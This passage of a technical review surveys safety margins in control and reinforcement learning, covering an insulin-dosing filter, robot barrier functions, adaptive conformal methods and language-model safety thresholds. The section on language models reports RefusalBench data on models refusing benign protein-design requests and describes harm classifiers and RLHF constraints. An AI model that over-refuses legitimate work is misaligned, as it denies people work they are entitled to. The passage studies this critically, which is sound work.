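The researchers then added a safety filter without retraining the policies. It takes the policy's most likely insulin doses, pairs each with every meal size, and predicts the patient's glucose over the next two hours. The predictor is a neural network that adapts to each patient from recent readings. If the predicted glucose for an action crosses a threshold, the filter makes that action much less likely but doesn't forbid it.

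The filter penalises any action with a predicted minimum glucose below 80 mg/dL, which leaves a margin of 10 above the threshold for low glucose (70). It also has an emergency rule that uses the current reading instead of a prediction. When the reading falls below 60, the filter pushes the policy to recommend carbohydrates and no insulin, which leaves a margin of 6 above the threshold for severely low glucose (54).

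A theorem connects the larger margin to the predictor's error. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the predictor never overestimates glucose by more than ε during the two hours. If the filter permits only actions with a predicted minimum of at least 70 + ε, the actual minimum is at least

(70 + ε) − ε = 70

with the same probability. The wall robot's allowance for position error follows the same logic.

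The theorem is sound for a filter that blocks actions outright, but the choice of ε = 10 has weak support. Kwon and colleagues set it at about twice the predictor's root-mean-square error, which was 4.42 on held-out data. That figure averages over all moments in the two hours, whereas the theorem requires a bound on the worst overestimate at any moment. They don't estimate α for this margin.

The errors were also much larger in another test. The mean absolute error on test patients, listed in an appendix by age group and setting, ranged from 8.1 to 30.0 mg/dL and exceeded the margin of 10 mg/dL in five of the nine groups. For children with type 1 diabetes, the average error was three times the margin. Adapting the predictor to each patient reduced the errors by only 1–10%.

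The predictive check is also off whenever the current reading is between 60 and 80, because small amounts of noise in this band made the filter overreact and repeatedly recommend carbohydrates. The band includes both the buffer zone (70 to 80) and readings already past the limit (60 to 70). There, the patient depends on the policy and on simpler rules, which discourage large insulin doses above 70 and refuse all of them below 70. The theorem doesn't cover decisions in this band. The margin can therefore make glucose enter the buffer zone less often, but it doesn't help once glucose is there.

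### Whether the margin or the predictor helped

The filter improved time in range for most policies on the new patients. The table shows the gain in percentage points for two of the stronger algorithms.

| Setting | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 with pump | +8.1 | +4.7 |
| Type 2 with pump | +14.2 | +13.5 |
| Type 2 without pump | +4.5 | +5.2 |

The 13–14% gains in the paper's summary are for type 2 diabetes with a pump. A separate test pooling all three settings found gains of 5.6 points for PPO-Lagrangian and 3.5 for CPO, compared with 5.0 and 3.6 when patients accepted only half of the recommendations. The filter helped weak policies less because it can only choose among actions that the policy proposes. In type 1 diabetes, CUP's time in range did not improve.

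These results don't isolate the margin's effect from the predictor's, because the filtered policies had the margin, the predictor and a cap on insulin doses, and the unfiltered ones had none of them. The appendices vary the strength of the penalty, the size of the predictor, the prediction horizon and the patients' compliance, but not the threshold. Running the same predictor with thresholds of 70, 75, 80 and 90 would show what the margin contributes.

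The closest comparison is with a filter that uses fixed rules instead of predictions. It blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, which amounts to a margin of 30. For PPO-Lagrangian in type 1 diabetes, the rate of low-glucose events was 13.3% without a filter, 4.0% with the predictive filter and 3.5% with the fixed rules. But the fixed rules raised the rate of high-glucose events from 2.0% to 14.2% and reduced time in range from 78.7% to 73.2%. This suggests that a large margin can prevent low glucose without a predictor, and that the predictor mainly helps by making the filter less conservative. The comparison isn't clean, because the rule-based filter also forces insulin doses when glucose is very high.

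### A bound that grows with the shift

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, gives a bound on the probability of a violation at a given step after conditions change:

P(violation) ≤ α + L·δ,

where α is the probability under the old conditions, δ is the size of the change and L measures how sensitive safety is to it.

The bound assumes that the system's transition probabilities and its safety cost change at most in proportion to δ, a property called Lipschitz continuity. A tyre that suddenly loses its grip may violate this assumption. Tomashevskiy only sketches the proof and doesn't estimate L, so the bound describes how risk can grow but gives no figure for any real system.

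Suppose the error in the wall robot's stopping position follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 0.05 m, so that a margin of 0.116 m gives a 1% risk per run. If a new floor adds δ metres to the stopping distance, L is the height of the normal curve's peak, 0.4/σ, or 8 per metre. When δ is 0.05 m, the bound is 41% and the actual risk is 9%. On the wet floor, where δ is 0.25 m, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 100%, while the actual risk is 99.6%.

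A more accurate robot can use a smaller margin, but a smaller change in conditions is then enough to make that margin too small. If σ were only 0.01 m, a margin of 0.023 m would give the same 1% risk on the old floor. But L would then be 40 per metre, and an extra 0.05 m would raise the risk to 99.6%.

Tomashevskiy also tested a method that tightens the safety threshold when a forecast change is too large for the agent to adapt to safely. In a simulated motorway merge, violations in the 1,000 steps after a change in traffic fell from 6.9% to 4.4% of steps. However, the traffic had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so each 1,000-step period contained hundreds of other changes. The test therefore doesn't show how well an agent recovers from a single change, and it doesn't check the bound.

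### Robots with changed dynamics

*Learning When to Act* (2026) describes controllers that choose how long to wait before their next update. The tests changed the mass of simulated systems by 30% in either direction but left the safety thresholds unchanged. With 30% less mass, a classical controller failed on a pendulum and on a cart that balances a pole, because both moved faster than its model predicted. A learned controller with a safety filter remained stable. On the cart, its average interval between updates fell by 37% to 0.20 s, and the filter's activation rate was 13.9%. With 30% more mass, the interval recovered fully.

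Training on masses that varied by up to 40% removed this sensitivity and barely reduced performance with the normal mass. If designers know the range of conditions, training across it may therefore reduce performance less than a larger margin would.

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, found that a margin can arise without anyone specifying a distance. They trained policies with a penalty for violations and a reward for choosing actions randomly. A policy that acts randomly at the edge of a cliff will soon fall off, so it learns to stay where many actions are safe. The resulting policies were more robust to noise in their actions. But this margin depends on how the designer weights the reward for randomness, and its size isn't stated, so it can't be compared directly with an error budget.

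The same change in conditions can affect some constraints on a robot more than others. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) tested a policy for a walking robot on increasingly difficult terrain. From the easiest to the hardest level, the share of time in violation rose from 11.7% to 15.1% for one soft constraint and from 5.2% to 8.2% for another. Violations of the limits on motor torque and foot contact barely changed, a difference that a single violation rate for all constraints would have hidden.

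*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports simulations in which the controller's model of a humanoid robot was wrong. The feet overlapped by more than 3 cm without a filter, but never touched with a CBF filter that included a robust term. This supports using a filter, but testing a CBF filter without the robust term under the same conditions would be a better test of the margin.

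### From simulation to hardware

Moving from a simulator to a real robot changes both the dynamics and the sensor noise. In *ORN-CBF* (2025), researchers trained a neural network on synthetic data to serve as a CBF, then used it on a small ground robot among randomly placed obstacles. The learned function sometimes dipped slightly below zero because the model was inexact and the measurements were noisy, but a small buffer zone around the obstacles kept the robot from hitting them. This is direct evidence that a physical margin helps, though it comes from only ten runs per method.

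A four-legged robot in *Winning a Won Game* (2026) had to jump across a 25 cm gap and stay safe after landing. Its filter allowed for disturbances during training, partly to prepare for the move to hardware. The researchers ran 1,000 simulated episodes with each filter, and the real robot then reproduced the successful jump. This shows that the move to hardware is possible but doesn't establish a violation rate there.

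*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports another hardware test, on a course much like the wet floor. A four-legged robot had to cross a sideways-sloping ramp covered in slippery plates at 1 m/s. A CBF filter that assumed no disturbance consistently let the robot slide out of the safe set. The researchers then sized a margin from 5,000 steps recorded on the ramp, and the robot succeeded in four of five runs, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 66%. Because the margin was sized on the same ramp, the test supports recalibrating on site but gives little evidence about whether a margin sized elsewhere would hold.

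The filters in *LEAP-CBF* (2026) learned to avoid a drone that flew straight at constant speed, but in the hardware test the drone kept turning towards the robot at random. When it turned into the robot's path, a filter based on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a standard way to compute safe sets, failed to prevent a collision. The paper's own filter avoided the collision and had the highest safety rate overall.

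### Budgets unseen in training

A policy can also face a cost budget it did not train with. Sootla and colleagues' policies performed fairly well in this case when there was one budget. Ni, You and colleagues (2026) studied several budgets at once in *CORMA*. Their policy learns from recorded data and takes the remaining budgets as inputs. On a simulated drone task, it had separate budgets for collisions, flying too fast and flying too slowly.

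The tests used combinations of budgets that differed from those in the data by up to 5%, 10% and 15%. The comparison methods violated their budgets more as this difference grew, while CORMA kept all three costs within budget. But these shifts are small, and the detailed test covers only one task. Even with budgets that did appear in its data, CORMA broke the limits in four of 30 combinations of task and budget.

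### Metres, seconds and learned scores

A designer can state a margin in physical units, in predicted time or as a threshold on a learned score. The next table gives the wall robot's budget at three speeds, both as a distance and as the time to reach the wall at constant speed.

| Speed | Distance, dry | Distance, wet | Time, dry | Time, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.19 m | 0.25 m | 0.38 s | 0.50 s |
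| 1 m/s | 0.45 m | 0.70 m | 0.45 s | 0.70 s |
| 2 m/s | 1.35 m | 2.35 m | 0.68 s | 1.18 s |

On the dry floor, the required distance grows sevenfold between the lowest and highest speeds, while the required time less than doubles. A margin in seconds therefore needs less adjustment when speed changes. It has no such advantage when grip changes, because water increases the required distance and time by the same percentage. A margin in seconds also depends on predicting motion, so the predicted time to collision is wrong if a drone turns.

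A margin in metres is the same distance everywhere, and anyone can check it with a tape measure. It may still be too small, but a designer who knows why can fix it. For example, changing the deceleration in the braking formula from 2 m/s² to 1 m/s² corrects the margin at every speed.

A learned score has no such fixed meaning. A network's output of 0.1 may correspond to 10 cm of clearance in one building and none in another, and finding out requires new data. In the ORN-CBF experiments, the learned value crossed zero, but the buffer in real space still prevented collisions. Cai and colleagues compared a guard based on explicit rules with a learned classifier in the video game Seaquest, starting from dangerous situations that were not in the training data. The median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps with the rules and 4,156 with the classifier. This is weak evidence for robots,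 since a video game has no worn brakes or dirty sensors. AutoCost's learned cost transferred to new tasks, but those tasks used the same kind of sensors. Classifiers that screen the output of language models face similar shifts, which a later section covers.

Expressing a margin in physical units doesn't help if the margin applies to a learned prediction. The diabetes filter's margin was in mg/dL, but the prediction could be wrong by more than the margin. The evidence favours margins in physical units on quantities that the system measures directly, set by a formula whose inputs someone can measure again. This ranking is inferred from separate studies, none of which compares all three kinds of margin on the same system.

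### Checks before deployment

Each line of the error budget needs a new measurement under the worst conditions the system may run in. For the wall robot, one emergency stop on a wet floor would reveal the problem. Calculating how much change the margin can absorb also helps. An extra 0.10 m would cover braking as weak as 1.43 m/s² at 1 m/s, so operators would know to keep the robot off any floor where it brakes more weakly than that.

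The next step is to keep the margin fixed and vary the conditions until violations begin. The changes should go in both directions, because the dangerous one isn't always obvious. The classical controller failed with the lighter cart, though many people would expect a heavier one to be the harder case. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) varies gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction over a broad range, between 0.3 and 1.7, during training, and then tests the agents on conditions outside the training distribution.

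Designers should also repeat the calibration with the final controller and its margin in place. Suppose a margin from 99 earlier runs was meant to cover 95% of future ones. If nothing has changed, the chance that four or more of 20 new runs exceed it is below 3%, so seeing that many is good evidence of a shift. Seeing none is less informative, because it rules out only exceedance rates above about 14%. Designers should also check the errors separately for each group of users or type of site. One average over all the diabetes patients would have hidden the errors of 30 mg/dL among children.

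Recording how often the safety filter steps in under normal conditions is also useful, because a later rise can warn of trouble before any violation. In *Learning When to Act*, the filter's activation rate rose steadily with the size of the disturbance, while every episode still ended safely. But a filter can only react to what its model covers. On the wet floor, the wall robot's monitor would detect nothing unusual until the brakes failed to slow the robot as expected. The fallback therefore needs its own test, with a full emergency stop from top speed on the worst permitted floor.

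## Adjusting the margin during operation

A fixed margin for the wall robot has to be large enough for the wettest floor it may meet, so the robot gives up space unnecessarily on a dry one. Several methods instead adjust the margin while the system runs, based on its recent errors. FlexDOME's margin also changes over time, but on a fixed schedule during training.

### Adaptive conformal inference

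Split conformal calibration sets the margin once, from ranked past errors, and works only if future runs resemble past ones. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced *adaptive conformal inference* (ACI) in 2021 for data that change over time. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, give its update rule as

a ← a + η(α − miss),

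where α is the target miss rate, η is a step size, and "miss" is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. The new margin is the smallest value that covers a share 1 − a of the recorded errors, so the margin grows when a falls.

Suppose a robot predicts its distance from the wall one step ahead. Its recorded errors are spread evenly from 0 to 10 cm, and for simplicity the list of errors stays fixed. The margin is then 10(1 − a) cm. With α = 10% and η = 0.05, each step without a miss raises a by 0.005, and each miss lowers it by 0.045.

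| Event | a | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 9.00 cm |
| One quiet step | 0.105 | 8.95 cm |
| Nine more quiet steps | 0.150 | 8.50 cm |
| A miss | 0.105 | 8.95 cm |
| A second miss in a row | 0.060 | 9.40 cm |
| A third | 0.015 | 9.85 cm |
| A fourth | −0.030 | The largest error that can occur |

One miss cancels nine quiet steps, so the margin drifts until about one step in ten is a miss. Adding up the updates over T steps shows this exactly:

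number of misses = αT + (a_start − a_end)/η.

When a is below zero, the margin covers every possible error, so no miss can occur and a never falls below −0.045 in this example. The number of misses can therefore exceed αT by at most 2.9, so at most 102 misses can occur in 1,000 steps. This limit holds however conditions change, because it follows from the update rule alone.

### Why a good average can hide a dangerous period

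The same equation also keeps the miss rate from staying below the target. If no misses occur for a while, the margin shrinks until they return. In the example, it reaches zero after 180 steps without a miss, or 18 s at ten updates per second.

Suppose the floor then becomes slippery and every error exceeds 10 cm. ACI needs 23 misses in a row, or 2.3 s, to restore the full margin. Yet 23 misses are only 2.3% of 1,000 steps, well within the 10% target. A miss leads to a violation only if the robot is close to the limit, but a margin near zero lets it get that close.

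A larger step size makes the margin both recover and shrink faster. With η = 0.2, six misses restore the full margin from zero, but it takes only 45 steps without a miss to remove it.

*Quantile tracking* works similarly but adjusts the margin directly. It adds k(1 − α) to the margin after a miss and subtracts kα after a step without one, where k is a step size. Its guarantee also covers only the long-run average.

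### Responding to severity

Wu and colleagues object that ACI makes the same correction after a near miss as after a catastrophic failure. In their cost-aware version, a miss that leads to a violation counts as 1 + βc instead of 1, where c is the severity of the violation on a scale from 0 to 1 and β is a weight. With β = 4 and c = 0.5, such a miss counts as 3 and lowers a by 0.145 instead of 0.045. Seven such misses would restore the full margin from zero, compared with 23 ordinary ones.

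If some action always satisfies the current margin, the long-run violation rate per step is provably at most α, and the average severity per step is provably at most α/β.

One of their tests uses MountainCar, a simulation in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill. They designed the task so that better performance pushes the car out of the safe set.

| Method | Target miss rate | Violation rate per step | Average severity (first row = 1) | Task cost (lower is better) |
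|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ACI | 10% | 5.98% | 1 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware ACI | 10% | 1.53% | 0.21 | −1.91 |
| Standard ACI | 1% | 0.89% | 0.06 | −1.94 |

With the same target, the cost-aware version had about a quarter as many violations as standard ACI. But standard ACI with a 1% target did better on all three measures. Weighting by severity lowers the miss rate, so much of the improvement may come from effectively using a stricter target. Another simulation supports the weighting more directly. After the dynamics changed, the cost-aware version recovered after one violation, while standard ACI had ten in the same period. However, this is a single selected excerpt with a target miss rate of 50%.

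### Testing smaller margins with e-values

ACI reduces the margin whenever nothing goes wrong. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) requires stronger evidence before reducing it. The controller starts with a full margin that the designer already knows to be safe, tests several smaller candidates on live data, and uses the smallest one that passes.

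The tests use the *barrier loss*, which is how far the safety function h falls below its predicted value after a step. A margin is large enough for a step if it is at least as large as this loss. The controller can compare every candidate margin with the same observed loss, so it can test a margin without using it.

Each candidate has an evidence score that starts at 1. The paper's example multiplies the score by 1.05 after each step in which the loss stays within the candidate, and by 0.55 after any other step. The candidate passes when its score reaches 20. This takes 62 steps if the loss always stays within the candidate (1.05⁶² ≈ 20.6), or 75 steps in total if the loss exceeds it once.

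To see why this works, suppose the candidate is too small and the loss exceeds it at least 10% of the time. The average multiplier is then at most

0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1.

The score, called an *e-value*, behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair at best. *Ville's inequality* limits the chance that the money ever grows twentyfold to at most one in 20, however long the game lasts. The controller can therefore check the score after every step, whereas repeated checks with an ordinary significance test would increase the chance of passing a bad margin by luck.

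Passing shows only that the risk was below 10% at some point during the test. Trakas and colleagues give an example using simulated stock prices, where the "margin" is an allowance for the daily loss. One candidate passed on day 725, but its risk later rose back above the threshold.

The method therefore also needs a known bound on how fast the risk can rise. If the risk limit is 30% and the test checks that the risk is below 25%, the buffer is five percentage points. The controller can use the candidate only while the bound guarantees that the risk has risen by no more than five points since any moment in the test. New tests start at regular intervals, and the controller returns to the full margin if no candidate has a valid result.

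### The maze study

Trakas and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a 9 m by 9 m maze, with 200 runs per method. Every 0.2 s, a random push displaced the robot by up to 1 cm, and the typical size of the pushes changed slowly. The full margin was 1 cm per step. The table shows how often h fell faster than the barrier condition allows, which is not the same as a collision.

| Method | Average margin (share of full) | Time to goal | Steps that broke the barrier condition |
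|---|---|---|---|
| Full margin | 100% | 54.4 s | 0.0% |
| No margin | 0% | 48.7 s | 24.9% |
| Quantile tracking | 50% | 51.2 s | 8.0% |
| E-values, tightest bound on rising risk | 52% | 51.3 s | 7.4% |
| E-values, loosest bound on rising risk | 97% | 54.4 s | 0.1% |

The best e-value variant recovered 3.1 s of the 5.7 s lost to the full margin. Quantile tracking had almost the same averages, but its margin exceeded the 30% risk limit at least once in 65.5% of runs, compared with 99.5% for ACI. None of the e-value runs exceeded the limit, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5% of runs. This is good evidence that two methods with similar averages can differ greatly in the risk they take at individual steps.

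But a 30% risk per step is very lenient. The paper also bounds the probability that the robot leaves the safe set during a run. With these settings, that bound reaches 100% within five steps of when the controller could first reduce its margin, and a typical run has about 250 steps.

The maze results also can't show whether any of these margins prevented collisions. A failed run counted as 120 s, and each method's times varied by only a few tenths of a second, so the robot must have reached the goal in every run, even without a margin. The safety function already included some clearance from obstacles, which may explain this.

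A simple calculation raises another doubt. The designers told the controller that pushes were at most 1 cm and equally likely in every direction. From this alone, the chance that a push moves the robot more than 0.6 cm towards a flat wall is at most

arccos(0.6)/π = 29.5%.

The chance is smaller for round obstacles. A fixed margin of 60% would therefore meet the 30% limit near any single obstacle without live testing. The comparison doesn't include such a margin, so it doesn't show how much the tests contributed.

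The method also depends heavily on the bound on rising risk. The tightest bound used detailed knowledge of the obstacles' shapes, and the margin barely shrank with the loosest one. In a separate test where conditions could change ten times as fast, the average margin stayed at 100% because the bound used up the buffer about as quickly as a candidate could pass. Ignoring the bound made the margins smaller, but 5.5% to 20% of runs then exceeded the risk limit, depending on the environment and the rate of change.

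### When a new margin changes the data

A new margin can make its own calibration data out of date, as with the robot that took a new route past a glass partition. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a system has to keep its position x at or above zero. The system's model predicts that a positive command increases x, but the command actually decreases it.

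The calibration runs use a constant command of −0.3, which moves the system away from the limit, so every run is safe. The model's errors in these runs give a margin of 1.34. A CBF filter with this margin then issues a large positive command that is meant to move the system further from the limit but drives it across the limit from every starting position. With the same barrier gain of 0.5 and no margin, the filter would have kept the system safe.

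A model with the wrong sign is unusual, but the same loop can arise around people. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) simulates a pedestrian who moves away from a car, more strongly the closer it comes. The car's predictions ignore this reaction. They are fairly accurate while the car keeps far away, so a small margin seems sufficient. But with that margin the car drives closer, and the pedestrian's stronger reaction makes the predictions worse.

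Both papers update the margin between batches of runs and limit how far it can move. If r is the current margin and q is the calibrated error from runs with that margin, the next margin r′ must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|,

where κ is a bound on how much the errors can grow for each unit of change in the margin. Adding a worst-case allowance of this kind to a calibrated error is called *adversarially robust conformal prediction*. For κ below 1, the smallest solution is

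- r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q is at most r,
- r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q is greater than r.

In a test with simulated quadcopters, the starting margin was 8 m, the calibrated error was 1.31 m and κ was 0.6. Cutting the margin straight to 1.31 m could have increased the errors by up to 4 m. The rule instead gave (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 m, and after four more updates the margin was about 1 m. When the margin is too small, the rule raises it past the measured error. For example, with a margin of 1 m and an error of 1.2 m, the next margin would be 1.5 m.

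In the pedestrian study, the margin was meant to cover the prediction error in 90% of runs. The robust rule met this target throughout. Recalibrating without the allowance reduced coverage to almost zero in the early batches, and coverage recovered only once the margin had settled.

The 2026 paper tested a CBF filter in a maze with 17 round obstacles, also with a 90% target. Coverage was 66.8% with a single calibration, 87.2% with recalibration alone and 99.8% with the robust rule, so the robust rule's allowance was probably larger than necessary. All three methods kept the robot safe in every run, as did every method in the quadcopter test. The two studies therefore support the claim about coverage but don't show that higher coverage prevents accidents.

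The designer also needs a value for κ. The formula gives a value that grows exponentially with the length of a run, so it can be far too cautious for long runs. The proof that the margin settles requires κ to be below one third. The quadcopter test did not meet this condition, but its margin settled anyway. Each update in these tests took at least 200 runs, so the method suits a system that repeats the same task many times.

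### Changing the barrier gain

A controller can also adapt how fast the system may approach its limit. *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (Parwana and Panagou, 2023) lets the barrier gain change over time by a rule the designer chooses. With an exact model, this doesn't weaken the basic guarantee, because the CBF condition prevents h from decreasing when h is zero, whatever the gain.

Satisfying several constraints at once is difficult. Suppose the simplified robot, which reaches any commanded speed instantly, is 0.2 m from a wall in front of it, and a cart 0.2 m behind it approaches at 0.5 m/s. With a gain of 1 per second for both constraints, the wall constraint limits the robot's forward speed to at most 0.2 m/s, but the cart constraint requires at least 0.3 m/s. Raising the gain for the cart to 1.5 per second lowers the required speed to 0.2 m/s, which satisfies both constraints.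 If the cart keeps coming, however, the robot will run out of space whatever the gains are.

An optimal-decay CBF changes the gain when this conflict occurs. Parwana and Panagou try to prevent it by limiting how the gains may change, so that at least one command continues to satisfy every constraint. If the designer's rule for changing the gains would break this requirement, the controller uses a nearby rule that meets it.

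One method for groups of robots bases the gain on a "trust factor", which measures how easily a robot can currently satisfy its constraint with respect to a neighbour. The robot can then behave less conservatively around cooperative neighbours. But the trust factor reflects only current conditions, so a neighbour that has moved predictably could still cause a collision by turning sharply.

### When to let a margin shrink

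Quiet periods provide little evidence about rare events. To show that the risk per step is below 0.1%, even the fastest e-value test needs about 3,000 steps without an exceedance to reach a score of 20, and at the fastest setting a single exceedance resets the score to zero. Those steps also have to include the relevant conditions, such as wet floors.

Slow feedback can also make ACI reduce the margin too early. In the earlier example, if the wall robot detects each error 5 s late, ACI will treat the next 50 steps as error-free and reduce the margin by 2.5 cm. A safer rule leaves the margin unchanged until the outcome of a step is available.

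Some errors never appear in the feedback. If the distance sensor always reads 5 cm too long, the predicted distance and the next reading are both 5 cm too long. The barrier loss is then zero and the margin shrinks, even though the robot is closer to the wall than the sensor indicates. Live data can justify a smaller allowance for wheel slip, but a constant sensor offset needs a fixed allowance based on an independent measurement.

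The system must also be able to return to safety from any state it reaches under the smaller margin. Trakas and colleagues assume that the full margin leaves at least one allowed command in every state. The wall robot doesn't meet this assumption. Under a reduced margin, it can move deep into the buffer zone of the full margin, where, as described earlier, the filter may have no solution even though full braking would still stop the robot before the wall.

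The fallback should therefore be an action that is safe from every state the minimum margin allows, even if it can't restore the full margin immediately. Wu and colleagues suggest emergency braking or hovering. The designer also has to make the minimum margin large enough for that action to work in the worst permitted conditions.

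## Margins for language models and software agents

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to requests, and it can do harm by answering one it should have refused. Developers often guard against this with a classifier that scores how harmful a request or reply looks and blocks anything above a threshold. Like a distance sensor, the classifier makes errors, so a developer can lower the threshold to leave a margin for them.

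| Wall robot | Language model |
|---|---|
| Contact with the wall | A reply that helps someone do harm |
| Safety function h | The threshold minus the harm score |
| Safety margin | How far the developer lowers the threshold to allow for scoring errors |
| Buffer zone | Requests that only the lower threshold blocks |
| Conservatism | *Over-refusal*, meaning refusals of requests that the model should have answered |
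| Violation rate per run | Share of harmful requests that the model answers |

### What a lower threshold costs

Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 1% are harmful. The harm scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 2 for harmful requests and on 0 for harmless ones.

| Threshold | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
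| 1.0 | 1,590 | 157,000 |
| 0.5 | 670 | 305,000 |
| 0.0 | 230 | 495,000 |

Moving the threshold from 1.0 to 0.5 stops about 920 harmful answers and adds 148,000 false refusals, or about 160 for each harmful answer stopped. The price rises as the threshold falls. At a threshold t, a further small reduction refuses

99·e^(2 − 2t)

harmless requests for each harmful one it catches. The 99 is the ratio of harmless to harmful requests, and the other factor is the ratio of the heights of the two curves at t. The result is 99 at a threshold of 1.0, 269 at 0.5 and 732 at 0. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore the best choice only if one harmful answer is about 269 times as bad as one false refusal.

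A more accurate classifier gives the same protection while refusing far fewer harmless requests. If harmful requests scored 3 on average instead of 2, a threshold of 1.5 would also let through 670 of them but would refuse only 66,000 harmless requests.

### Over-refusal in biology

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured over-refusal in 19 models in May 2026. It used 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differed only in the target protein. The benign version used an ordinary human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled pathogen. Each model received every prompt five times. The table shows refusal rates for seven of the models.

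| Model (developer) | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

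Refusals of benign prompts more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, with no measurable benefit on this benchmark. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, and both versions refused all 15 separate prompts that openly asked for harmful help. The benchmark therefore couldn't show any improvement in refusing harmful requests, but the stricter behaviour may still help against requests that hide their purpose better.

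Weidener and colleagues rank the models by their dual-use refusal rate minus their benign refusal rate. Grok 4.20 comes first with a difference of 79 points, and Opus 4.7 has 23. This ranking counts every dual-use refusal as correct, although those prompts describe legitimate research, so it probably favours strict models.

Refusal rates also vary with the kind of task. With ordinary human proteins, the four Claude models in the test together refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. Nearly all their refusals had the same stated reason, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of a fixed filter rather than case-by-case judgement.

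Half of the 18 most capable models often gave partial answers to dual-use prompts, leaving out details or adding warnings, much as a robot might slow down near a person instead of stopping. A refusal rate alone doesn't measure these partial answers.

### Safe RLHF and its confidence margin

Developers can also build the limit into training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to earn a high reward. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) collects separate comparisons for helpfulness, which train a reward model, and for harmfulness, which train a cost model. It then uses the Lagrangian method described earlier to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit, usually zero.

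The average comes from a sample of replies, so the true average may be above the limit even when the measured one is below it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a margin for this error. Their method, HC-RLHF, tests the trained model on n replies to prompts that it did not train on, and accepts it only if

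average cost + t·s/√n ≤ 0,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t is about 1.28 for 90% confidence. If the model fails, the method returns no model at all.

With s = 5, the margin is 0.64 for 100 test replies and 0.10 for 4,000, because it shrinks in proportion to the square root of n. During training, the method uses a larger margin so that the model is likely to pass the final test. This larger margin also depends on the number of replies in each training batch. With 100 replies per batch and 4,000 test replies, it would be 2.8, about 27 times the margin in the final test.

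In 30 training runs with a target of 90% confidence, HC-RLHF never returned a model whose average cost exceeded the limit. Thirty runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, just under the 10% that the target allows, though the runs were not fully independent because they used resampled data. In another test, the researchers lowered the limit in steps from 0 to −12, training only one model per setting. Safe RLHF exceeded the limit at −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met it at every step.

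The margin didn't seem to reduce helpfulness. GPT-4 compared replies to 100 prompts and judged HC-RLHF's more helpful in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30. It judged HC-RLHF's more harmless in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29. A tighter limit can't raise the best achievable reward, so the gain in helpfulness must have another cause, such as Safe RLHF's training not reaching the best policy.

The guarantee covers only the average of a learned cost, and it assumes users send the same kinds of prompts as in the training data.

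### A limit for every prompt

In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) replace the average limit with a constraint on each training prompt. The model's probability of refusing must be above one threshold for every harmful prompt and below another for every harmless prompt, which limits over-refusal directly. Each constraint has its own multiplier, so training pushes hardest on the prompts where the model keeps violating the constraint.

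With individual constraints, a language model with 7 billion parameters refused 100% of harmful prompts in a held-out set, and its win rate fell by 5% on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow ordinary instructions. With average constraints, the win rate fell by 9% at the same refusal rate. The average loss on the worst 5% of prompts was 0.09 with individual constraints and 0.31 with average ones.

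When the researchers tightened the average limit on a different task, ranking search results, a long tail of large violations remained. The pattern was similar in Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tasks.

After a perfect score on one set of prompts, the model did slightly worse on a second set of harmful prompts, where a separate cost model classified 96% of its replies as harmless, compared with 53% and 78% for two versions with average constraints. Hounie and colleagues also let training loosen individual constraints in exchange for a penalty. This kept the model closer to its original, helpful behaviour, but the share of harmless replies fell to between 60% and 77%, depending on the size of the penalty.

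### Thresholds applied while the model writes

Other methods intervene as the model writes, without changing its weights. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeThink, a method for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A separate model scores the safety of each reasoning step. If the score falls below a threshold, SafeThink rejects the step and inserts the words "Wait, think safely" before the reasoning model tries again.

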